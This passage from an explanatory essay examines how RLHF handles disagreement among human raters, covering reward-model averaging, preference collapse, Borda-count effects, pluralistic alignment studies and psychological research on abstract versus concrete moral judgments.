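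This is compatible with realism. Waldron thinks a procedure's chance of reaching the truth about rights also matters, and notes that democracies exclude children from voting partly to secure mature judgment. He also cares about what the majority decides, and in a passage reproduced in *Waldron on Democracy* he warns democrats against being nonchalant about the fate of individual rights.

Critics ask why an equal say matters if the outcome is no worse without it. Howard describes how the philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects several arguments that rest on respect for persons, and asks what complaint excluded people would have if justice were better served by excluding them. Waldron has a good reply, based on his argument in *Law and Disagreement* that people disagree about rights themselves. Anyone who excludes voters for the sake of a just outcome has to assume an answer to the question the vote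 was meant to settle.

The case for majority rule is weaker for chatbots than for laws. Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics* that Waldron's theory starts from a felt need for a common decision despite disagreement. A country needs one tax law, but a chatbot can present both views or answer different users differently. The raters are also usually people who signed up for paid online work, not the people who will live with the decision, so following their majority doesn't give the public an equal say.

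### One prompt, ten raters

Suppose ten raters compare the two answers to the manager. Six prefer answer 1, with its moral objection, and four prefer the neutral answer 2.

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment to more cases, the designers' view determines which labels to keep. Designers who want a neutral tone can discard the six majority labels as errors, and designers who want the moral objection can discard the other four.

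If raters are supplying evidence about a moral fact, how much a dissenting label counts depends on how reliable the rater is. If the two answers start out equally likely and raters' errors are independent, each label multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater is right. This factor is 1.5 for a rater who is right 60% of the time. If six such raters choose answer 1 and four choose answer 2, the odds for answer 1 are 1.5⁶ to 1.5⁴, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. But if one of the four dissenters is right 90% of the time, that rater's label multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 1.5, and answer 2 becomes more likely, at 73%.

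Coyne mentions that people in an affected group may foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to give some raters such weight. Women who have been turned down for leadership jobs might be better judges of what the manager needs to hear. But without an answer key, nobody can measure whether they are right 90% or 60% of the time, so the weights themselves would depend on a contested judgment.

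If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, the four dissenting labels aren't errors, so all ten stay and the result is the 60/40 split. But ten raters are far too few to measure public opinion. Even if they were a random sample, six votes out of ten would be compatible with public support anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

If the raters have authority, the developer counts all ten votes equally, adopts answer 1, and keeps the four dissenting labels on record. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. If the same four people lost every time, fairness might require giving their votes more weight, even though nothing suggests they are right more often.

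An ordinary instruction such as "choose the better answer" leaves raters to decide for themselves what "better" means. One may guess at company policy, another may consider what most people would find preachy, and a third may choose according to how they think chatbots ought to behave. A six-to-four split among such raters would combine answers to different questions, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains why agreement between raters is often low.

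Coyne proposes dividing the task into parts and using a suitable model for each. For the manager's prompt, lawyers could check the warning about penalties, the designers could set the tone, and a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should take a moral stand. Someone would still have to decide how much each part counts, which Coyne acknowledges is another question for the same three models. The parts also overlap here, because a designer who insists on a neutral tone has already settled much of what the panel was supposed to decide.

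## What does a reward model learn when raters disagree?

A reward model learns roughly what share of raters preferred each answer, but not why they disagreed. If 60 of 100 raters respond to the manager's prompt by choosing answer 1, which contains the moral objection, and 40 choose the neutral answer 2, the reward model will give answer 1 a slightly higher reward. The difference in reward will be the same whether the raters on each side are convinced or none of them is sure.

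### The same labels from different people

Suppose two groups of 100 people compare the same two answers. In the first group, 60 people always choose answer 1 and 40 always choose answer 2. In the second, everyone leans slightly towards answer 1 and picks it 60% of the time. If each person judges the pair once, both groups produce about 60 labels for answer 1 and 40 for answer 2.

With g as the gap between the two rewards, the average penalty per label is:

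penalty = −0.6 × ln σ(g) − 0.4 × ln(1 − σ(g))

The penalty is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, which means g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. This calculation uses no information about the raters except the 60%, so a third population would also fit, in which everyone firmly prefers answer 1 but picks the other answer by mistake 40% of the time.

Showing people the same pair twice would separate the first two populations. Convinced raters would always repeat their choice, while undecided raters would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). But a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so it couldn't use this information even if the developer had it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as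 who the rater is, which instruction they followed, or random error.

The same averaging happens when groups differ in both size and opinion. If 70% of raters are in a group that picks answer 1 80% of the time, and the rest are in a group that picks it 13% of the time, the total is again about 60%. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves what it calls an impossibility result, that a single reward model must misrepresent a group by at least a certain amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. A single reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't rank answer 1 first for one group and answer 2 first for the other.

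### How training turns 60% into 98%

The last stage of training can turn a 60/40 split between two answers into a much larger preference for one of them. The split corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The ideal trained model weights each answer by e^(reward/β), so this gap multiplies the odds of answer 1 by 1.5^(1/β). If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the trained model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time.

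Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range even a tiny majority can take over:

| Raters who choose answer 1 | Trained model gives answer 1 if β = 1 | If β = 0.1 | If β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
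| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on the original model. If it gave answer 1 only 10% of the time, the 60/40 labels and a β of 0.1 would raise that to 87%. With no penalty, the trained model would always give the majority's answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, repeats the result. These figures describe the model that training aims for, but training usually stops before it gets there.

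Whether 98% is a problem depends on why the raters disagreed. If they all preferred answer 1 and the 40% of choices for answer 2 were mistakes, the trained model has corrected those mistakes, much as a majority vote would. But if 40% of the raters firmly preferred answer 2, the model now almost never gives the answer they wanted.

Slocum and colleagues recognise this. They mention that raters disagreed 37% of the time in Anthropic's 2022 data and cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. But as with MultiPref, random mistakes alone would explain that rate only if each rater chose against a shared opinion about 24% of the time, which is more often than people wavered in the kidney studies.

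Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its original behaviour and one that rewards variety. With the right setting, and an original model that favours neither answer, the trained model gives answer 1 in 60% of cases. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty with the same aim. It works only if the reward model accurately reflects people's preferences, and they intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a compromise between ordinary training and full proportionality worked best, because answer quality fell as variety increased.

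The raters may not want proportionality, either. Sixty percent of managers would get the moral objection and 40% the neutral answer, purely by chance. That may be a fair way to choose between synonyms, but someone who thinks every such manager should hear the objection is unlikely to be satisfied if only 60% do.

### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much. Suppose 60 people prefer answer 1, which is better for each of them by 1 unit of benefit, and 40 people prefer answer 2, which is better for each of them by 10 units. Giving everyone answer 1 produces 60 units, and giving everyone answer 2 produces 400. Answer 2 therefore has the higher average benefit, even though most people would label answer 1 as the better one.

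Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. For a poorer minority, the information may determine whether they can afford to go. A developer who trains on everyone's comparisons will teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

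The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. This is because two populations can produce identical labels even when their average benefits rank the answers in opposite orders. If the 60 preferred answer 1 by 10 units and the 40 preferred answer 2 by 1, answer 1 would have the higher average benefit, but the labels would not change. The reward model does rank answers by average benefit when the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way, as ordinary noise might.

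Inconsistency could reveal how much people care. If these 100 raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60 with a weak preference would pick answer 1 only 73% of the time, while the 40 with a strong preference would almost never pick it. Answer 1 would then get about 44 of the 100 labels and lose. If a developer replaced each label with that rater's usual choice, answer 1 would win 60 to 40, but the data would no longer show how strong anyone's preference was. But people can also waver over choices that matter a great deal to them.

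A more direct approach is to ask raters for scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's scores by ordinary least squares would recover the average benefit. But that works only if a 7 means the same to everyone, and raters differ considerably in strictness. Scoring also encourages people to exaggerate. Counting how strongly people feel isn't always desirable either, because the researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

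### A voting rule nobody chose

When there are more than two answers, a reward model can rank one first even though most people prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a measure adapted from a voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

Suppose there is a third answer to the manager, a curt refusal to help. The 60 people who want the moral objection rank it first, answer 2 second and the refusal last. The other 40 dislike being lectured so much that they rank answer 2 first, the refusal second and the moral objection last.

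| Answer | Preferred to answer 1 by | Preferred to answer 2 by | Preferred to answer 3 by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: moral objection | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2: neutral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| 3: curt refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer 1 beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but answer 2 has the highest average win rate because every rater prefers it to answer 3, the refusal. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives answer 2 a reward about 0.3 higher than answer 1. If the original model gave all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model would give answer 2 about 95% of the time. Without answer 3 in the data, it would give answer 1 in 98% of cases, even though the raters' preferences between answers 1 and 2 are the same.

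This outcome may be reasonable, since answer 2 is nobody's last choice, while 40% of people consider answer 1 the worst of the three. But the developer didn't decide to favour broadly acceptable answers, and the result depends on which answers happened to be compared. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. If they rarely saw the refusal, answer 1 could rank first again.

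The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. Suppose the 40 really prefer the moral objection to a curt refusal. Their honest ranking is 2, 1, 3, which gives answer 1 an average of 80% and answer 2 an average of 70%. If they pretend to prefer the refusal to the moral objection, they produce exactly the percentages in the table, and their favourite, answer 2, wins. Crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but an organised group that rates a public chatbot might.

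### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. In the simpler version, each answer gets a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and it reaches 0.6 when the fraction is about 0.25. A 60/40 split could therefore come from a small difference in means with a small spread, or from a difference ten times larger with ten times the spread. The model has to use comparisons with other answers to determine which fits better.

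The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, where some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They combined the two parts without telling the model which part each label came from. In the simpler version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in rewards in the helpful part and 77% in the harmless part, but only 53% in the combined data, a drop that showed the method could detect the missing information.

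The researchers also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A second version of the new method, which learns a probability for each of several reward levels, preferred it 32% of the time when each answer was scored by its average reward, but only 13% when each was scored by the bottom 1% of its range. The cautious scores were nearly as good as the ordinary model's at identifying helpful answers to harmless prompts (66% against 68%).

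This shows that the method can detect two conflicting instructions. Detecting people who disagree under the same instruction is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured how often a method would rate a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undisputed one, where guessing would score 50%:

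| Method | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained on majority labels | 46% | 48% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained on every label | 44% | 49% |
| Mean and spread, trained as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed | 55% | 57% |
| Mean and spread, improved by Zhang and colleagues | 62% | 58% |
| Predicted distribution of raters' 1–5 scores | – | 65% |

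In theory, an ordinary reward model should give disputed pairs smaller gaps, such as 0.41 for a 60/40 split, but the size of the gap did not help identify them. Training on every label instead of the majority label made little difference. The calculation for the 60/40 split assumes that the model has learned the right percentage for each pair, but a model has to estimate that percentage for pairs it has never seen. It may be hard to tell from the text which answers will divide people. And if raters' slips caused some of the splits, no model could predict those.

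The improved version uses more of the information in the labels, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. Even the best result is modest, since a model that scores 65% still gets about a third of such comparisons wrong.

AI judges don't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, it declared a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). In disputed pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who replaced the raters with this judge would get mostly decisive labels that didn't show where people disagreed.

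### Changing the raters and the rules for combining them

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices affect trained models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, and some were vile. On average, about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

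The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness, both from 0 to 1. In the table, a negative number for toxicity means a less toxic model:

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Raters' gender | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's ratings than with men's |
| Raters' politics | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives' |
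| Raters' ethnicity | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White than with Black raters' ratings |
| Rating scale | Change in toxicity: −0.242 with five points, −0.225 with three, −0.198 with two |
| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity: −0.242 with all ratings, −0.229 with averages, −0.158 with majority vote, −0.146 with one random rating, −0.039 with unanimous ratings only |
| Training method | Change in toxicity: −0.159 with direct preference optimization, −0.020 with group relative policy optimization |

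(The last method has the model write several answers at a time and reinforces those that score above the group's average.)

Technical choices mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used. The gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity less than training for low toxicity alone (−0.159 versus −0.243), as one would expect if the two standards sometimes conflict. Participants had also rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware answers as toxic.

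The differences between groups of raters are easy to overstate. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's (an odds ratio of 0.82), according to the regression tables in the paper's extended version (2025). The paper reports this as men rating answers 18% less toxic, which wrongly treats the odds ratio as a difference in scores. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44. One AI judge scored all the models, so those trained on liberal or White raters' feedback may have done better partly because the judge's scoring matched those raters' idea of emotional awareness.

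Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote. But averaging did almost as well, and it erases disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three 3s would. A simpler explanation is that the two best methods used every rating and the others discarded some. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which could explain why majority vote did little better than picking one rater at random. Requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the answers, or some 260, so its weak result may reflect a shortage of data.

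The experiment measures how well each model learned to avoid what GPT-4o-mini classifies as toxic. Because this is a single standard, a model could score very well after losing every minority view in the data. The results are good evidence against discarding ratings, but they don't show that any of the methods preserved a range of values.

The comparison of rating scales has a similar limitation, because participants used only the five-point scale. The researchers later converted their ratings to coarser scales, dropping neutral ratings from the two-point version. Participants might have answered differently if they had been given only two options.

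### Acceptable answers that come second

A forced choice can also make raters seem to disagree when they don't, because two people who would be happy with either answer may still choose different ones. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, letting them accept as many as they liked. The paper gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of why several answers might be valid. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

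On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. Chua and colleagues argue that a system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard others that also have majority support.

Two or more answers won majority support on 79% of prompts, but this would have happened on about 80% of prompts if participants had accepted answers at random at their overall rate of 65%. By a stricter measure, all three participants accepted the same two or more answers on 21% of prompts, only slightly above the roughly 18% expected by chance. These figures therefore don't show that the prompts had several answers with real consensus behind them, although the participants' written reasons suggest that some prompts did.

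Individuals' behaviour is better evidence. People accepted more than one answer to a prompt 70% of the time. If they had been asked to choose only the best one, their labels would not have shown this, and someone who barely preferred one good answer to another would have given the same label as someone who found the other answer offensive.

The study didn't train any models, so it's uncertain how much of this would be lost in RLHF. A reward model still scores the runner-up, and an answer that nearly everyone accepts could score almost as high as the winner. The loss would come later, when training with a small β would make the model give the winning answer almost every time, despite the narrow difference in scores. Answers also tied for first place on 44 of the 107 prompts, so the ranking of winners depended partly on how the researchers broke the ties.

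### Which methods fail when the labels are unstable?

Each way of handling disagreement relies on an assumption about where it came from. For the 60/40 split over the manager's prompt, with an original model that favours neither answer, the methods would work as follows:

| Method | What it assumes | If there are two convinced camps | If everyone is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Minority labels are mistakes | The 40 disappear | A slight leaning becomes a firm rule |
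| One reward model, every label kept | The split measures how much better one answer is | With a β of 0.1, the majority's answer appears 98% of the time | The same |
| Matching the split | The model should answer in the raters' proportions | Both camps get their share | The model copies the raters' indecision |
| A separate model for each group | Raters belong to stable groups | Both views survive | The groups may be accidental |
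| Protecting the worst-off group | Groups are stable and their rewards are comparable | The camps get a compromise | The least consistent group may get priority |

Majority vote works best when raters disagree because of random mistakes, and much worse when they have no opinion. If five raters choose by tossing coins, there is always a majority, and three times in eight it is at least four to one. Majority labels make these random results look like a real preference.

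Matching the split has the opposite weakness. If everyone prefers answer 1 but slips 10% of the time, a model that reproduces the labels will give the wrong answer to one manager in ten. Learning a spread of rewards has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count noisy choices as hidden context, so a wide spread may mean that people have conflicting values or that they found the answer hard to judge. In either case, it is safe to use the spread to flag answers for a closer look, but not to treat it as a description of people's values.

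Training a separate reward model for each group requires the most stable labels. Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation–maximization, which alternates between assigning raters to reward models and refitting each model to its raters. In one test, a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. Training with an ordinary reward model produced positive reviews regardless of length, while separate models could represent both preferences. But the researchers had constructed these two groups, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most work of this kind has relied on simulated disagreement.

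Real raters may not divide so neatly. The procedure would find two groups even among people who labelled at random, because some of their labels would match by chance. Developers can check for this by testing whether the groups predict labels held out of training. They also need many labels from each person, and Ali and colleagues' participants gave only five ratings of each quality. Sorting people by demographics instead would avoid that problem, but the low agreement within demographic groups suggests that each group's model would still average over disagreements within the group.

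Chakraborty and colleagues then train the chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. This protects minorities that a single reward model would ignore, but it can also give priority to a group with hardly any preference. Suppose members of one group choose answer 1 90% of the time, and members of another choose answer 2 60% of the time. The gap in reward between the two answers is 2.2 for the first group and 0.41 for the second. If each group's less preferred answer counts as zero and there is no penalty for departing from the original model, the first group's average reward is 2.2 times the share of answer 1, and the second group's is 0.41 times the share of answer 2. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, which happens when the chatbot gives answer 2 about 84% of the time. The chatbot favours the nearly indifferent group because that group's rewards are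 always small. Rescaling both groups' rewards to the same range would bring the split to 50/50, but it would also give a nearly indifferent group as much weight as one with a strong preference.

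## Do people answer abstract questions and concrete cases in the same way?

People often answer abstract questions and concrete cases differently. A person can agree that chatbots should not moralise and still prefer an answer that tells a manager it is wrong not to hire women over one that doesn't. In that case, a developer who polled the public on the principle would train a different chatbot from one who collected preference labels on the two answers. Most experiments on such reversals concern pay, rescue and law rather than chatbots. They keep the moral issue roughly the same and change how general the question is.

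### Genetic luck, scarce kidneys and a missing certificate

Many political philosophers hold that nobody deserves more money because of genetic luck, and some regard this as common sense. Freiman and Nichols, in *Is Desert in the Details?*, tested whether ordinary people agree. One group read a single sentence about people who earn more than others solely because of genetic advantages. This group mostly disagreed that such people deserve the extra money, with an average rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

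A second group read about Amy and Beth, two jazz singers who practise equally hard. Beth has a better voice because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. This group leaned towards saying that Beth deserves the extra money (4.6). A third group gave a similar answer about two jugglers (4.9). Judgments of whether the extra pay was fair followed the same pattern.

These differences are large, but the study was very small. Its published averages and test statistics are consistent with groups of 18, 14 and 14 people. For the singers, the gap was about 0.9 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6.

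Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021) provide better evidence in *Should you save the more useful?*, which reports eight experiments with 2,310 people in total. In a typical experiment, a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, a doctor and a long-term unemployed person. Some participants judged a proposal to save the doctor in this one emergency, on the grounds that this would benefit other people more. Others judged a general rule for such emergencies. People supported the single decision more than the rule, even when the rule covered only choices between a doctor and an unemployed person with equal medical need.

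The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Judgment | General version | Single case | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with better genes deserve higher pay (singers) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| People with better genes deserve higher pay (jugglers) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
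| Give the doctor the kidney | 3.9 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| Save the doctor from a burning building | 3.7 | 5.1 | 0.81 |
| Throw one person off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

In the last three rows, the average for the rule is close to the neutral midpoint. People supported the single decision but were divided or unsure about the rule, which is a milder conflict than accepting one and rejecting the other.

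*Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen, 2020) found that both lay and professional judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions about a concrete case and the abstract issue behind it, even though professionals apply general rules to cases for a living. A later chapter by two of these researchers, *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto* (Almeida and Struchiner, 2025), describes the materials. One example concerns a Brazilian law that requires a school-leaving certificate for university entry. In the abstract version, participants decide whether judges should make universities accept people without one. An intermediate version describes an unnamed pupil who has passed the entrance exam early. The concrete version names the pupil as Maria and adds her school in Rio de Janeiro and the university that offered her a place.

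The first experiment had 197 participants, most of them with some legal training. In another, 44 federal judges and appeal judges with an average of 20 years' experience also answered the abstract and concrete versions differently. A follow-up with 341 people in Poland, where courts have a reputation for interpreting the law literally, produced a similar effect. The estimated share who sided with the individual against the authorities rose from 36% in the abstract versions to 48% in the most concrete ones. For the 72 Polish judges alone, the gap between these versions could have been due to chance.

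In the experiments on genetic luck and kidneys described so far, each participant saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The inconsistency is inferred by comparing groups, though the inference is sometimes strong. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, review an experiment by Nichols and Knobe about an imaginary universe in which earlier events completely cause everything people do. In one group, 86% of participants said that nobody in that universe could be fully morally responsible. But 72% of another group said that a man there who killed his wife and children was fully responsible. If the two groups were alike, at least 58% of people (86 + 72 − 100) would give incompatible answers if they met each question on its own.

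### Why the answers differ

A popular explanation is that concrete cases provoke more emotion than general questions, such as anger about a murdered family or sympathy for a named schoolgirl. Nichols and Knobe tested this by describing two specific people in their imaginary universe, a rapist and a man who cheats on his taxes. They found that 64% of participants thought the rapist could be fully responsible, compared with 23% for the tax cheat. Both cases were concrete, so concreteness alone can't explain the difference. In the Brazilian experiments, the gap between abstract and concrete answers was largest among people with high empathy.

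However, Mandelbaum and Ripley cite a 2012 study in which patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion answered Nichols and Knobe's questions the same way healthy people did. Emotion also seems an unlikely reason to decide that a juggler deserves to earn more. Emotion may widen the gap in some cases without being the main cause in all of them.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that the mind may handle general statements and particular episodes differently, by analogy with memory for facts and memory for events. Mandelbaum and Ripley object that vividness alone shouldn't make anyone seem more responsible. A detailed description of a woman slowly buttering bread in a hallway doesn't make people blame her. They propose that people unconsciously believe someone must be responsible whenever a norm is broken. A killing clearly breaks a norm, while an unspecified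 action may not, so only the killing conflicts with the idea that nobody in that universe is responsible. This fits the dementia patients, who could presumably still recognise a broken norm. But as a theory of blame, it doesn't explain why people would give a doctor priority once but hesitate to make it a rule.

Psychological distance is a third possible explanation. According to construal-level theory, people think about distant events in abstract terms and about near ones in detail. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged distant wrongdoing more harshly, and argued that distance makes people rely on moral principles and overlook mitigating details. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to confirm this result but found the opposite. In their first study, 34 students answered questions about staying healthy, either "why" questions to encourage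 abstract thinking or "how" questions to encourage concrete thinking. They then judged acts such as cutting up an old flag for cleaning rags. The students who had answered "how" questions judged the acts more harshly. Three more small studies also found stronger judgments after concrete thinking, including warmer praise for good deeds.

The disagreement remains unresolved. When Eyal tried two of the new experiments in Israel, one leaned towards Gong and Medin's result but was not statistically significant, and the other showed little effect. Gong and Medin also repeated one of the original studies, asking 36 people to imagine the acts happening either tomorrow or in a year. They report harsher judgments of the acts set tomorrow, but their printed averages show the reverse (2.0 for tomorrow and 3.5 for next year, where higher means harsher). If those averages are correct, this study supports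 the theory they set out to challenge. The samples are too small and the results too inconsistent to use psychological distance to predict whether a concrete question will make raters stricter or more lenient.

### Are they really the same question?

People may also answer differently because the abstract and concrete versions contain different information. In the study on genetic luck, the abstract version is a single sentence about only genes and money. In the stories, both singers also work equally hard, Beth's performance is better, and audiences choose to pay for it. Someone could consistently believe that people deserve more pay for good work, whatever made it possible, but deserve nothing for their genes alone. To isolate the effect of concreteness, Freiman and Nichols could have included hard work and paying audiences in the abstract version too.

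The legal experiments have a similar problem. In the published examples, the concrete version adds that Maria wants to avoid the strain of retaking a competitive exam, which the intermediate version doesn't mention. This added detail is also a reason to help her. Matricardi argues in *Verdadeiras exceções*, a commentary on this research, that the research fails to separate at least three phenomena that fit the definition of the paradox, and that this distorts its findings. Mandelbaum and Ripley themselves note that "concrete" sometimes means more detail, sometimes a particular case instead of a general one, and sometimes our own world instead of an imaginary one.

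A rule also has wider effects than a single decision. It applies to people nobody has thought of yet, officials may abuse it, and it publicly gives some lives priority. Caviola and colleagues tested whether fear of later misuse explains the low support for rules. They told some participants that new hospital regulations would cancel the rule after one day, so it would apply only to that emergency. Support was only 4.1, compared with 5.0 for the single decision. Participants expected almost the same long-term harm from both (4.8 and 4.7), so worries about the future can't explain much of the gap.

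People may resist a rule even when they accept a decision it would produce. One suggested explanation is that they dislike trading one life against another unless they have to. An emergency forces the choice, but a committee drawing up a rule could try to prevent the emergency instead. People may also want someone to look at each patient individually. If either explanation is right, it isn't irrational to accept the decision and resist the rule.

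Most people probably take a statement such as "a chatbot should not moralise" to mean that it usually shouldn't, much as they accept that birds fly despite penguins. A rater who agrees with the statement but wants the chatbot to object to the manager's plan may be making an exception. The two answers would contradict each other only if the statement included "never", or if the rater could give no reason for treating this manager differently.

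### What happens when people see both versions

Showing people both versions lets them notice the difference and decide whether they stand by it. Caviola and colleagues did this with the burning building. When separate groups judged the two versions, average support was 5.2 for the single rescue and 4.1 for the rule (d = 0.68). When 92 people saw both on one page, the averages were 4.6 and 4.3 (d = 0.22). Of these 92 people, 75% supported both equally, 17% preferred the single rescue and 8% preferred the rule.

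The researchers conclude that most people couldn't justify the gap once they noticed it. They may be right, but seeing two similar questions on one page also suggests that the answers should match, and people like to appear consistent. The participants who gave equal ratings may have been correcting a mistake or only making their answers match.

It is also unclear which answer changes when people consider both the abstract question and the concrete case. In the burning building case, support for the single rescue fell while support for the rule hardly changed. Almeida and Struchiner report that Brazilian law students and judges who saw several versions usually gave the same answer to all of them, mostly by adjusting their answers to the concrete cases to match the abstract ones. Laypeople were less consistent. The original paper is more cautious and describes "no single pattern" across lay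 and expert participants or across exploratory and confirmatory studies.

People can also revise a principle after considering a concrete case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, first asked people about a principle of saving as many lives as possible, which they strongly endorsed. The participants then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects killing one person to save several. Afterwards they endorsed the principle less, and the change was still there hours later. The result may differ because this counterexample was much more compelling than the choice between a doctor and an unemployed person. People may revise whichever judgment they hold less firmly.

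Two concrete cases can affect each other in the same way. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, used two runaway-train dilemmas with 300 people. In one, flipping a switch diverts the train from three workers to a side track, where it kills one. In the other, a switch drops a man through a trapdoor, and his body stops the train before it hits five workers. When people saw only one dilemma, 75.5% would divert the train and 41% would drop the man. A third group saw both dilemmas happening at once, with time to flip only one switch:

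| | Drop the man, saving five | Divert the train, saving three | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping judged alone | 41% | – | 59% |
| Diverting judged alone | – | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both at once | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% follows from the new set of options, in which diverting the train means leaving the five to die. If everyone willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the train, the separate answers imply that 41% would do either, 34.5% would only divert, and 24.5% would do neither. Even if all of the 41% chose to drop the man to save more people, about 34.5% should still have chosen to divert. That leaves about 16 percentage points of the fall unexplained, and most of these went to doing nothing.

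Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who see both dilemmas together look for a principle they can easily state, such as saving the most lives or never harming anyone. When people see the cases separately, most judge as if harm as a side effect is better than harm as a means, but few can explain why. Comparing the cases may therefore lead people to drop a distinction they care about but can't put into words. A rater who compares several prompts at once could likewise become more consistent without getting better at expressing what they value.

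### Do people agree more about principles or about cases?

In 1960 the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg published a survey of voters in two American cities, Ann Arbor and Tallahassee. More than nine in ten agreed with general principles, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. Voters were far more divided over how to apply these principles, for example whether only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum or whether a communist should be allowed to make a speech in favour of communism.

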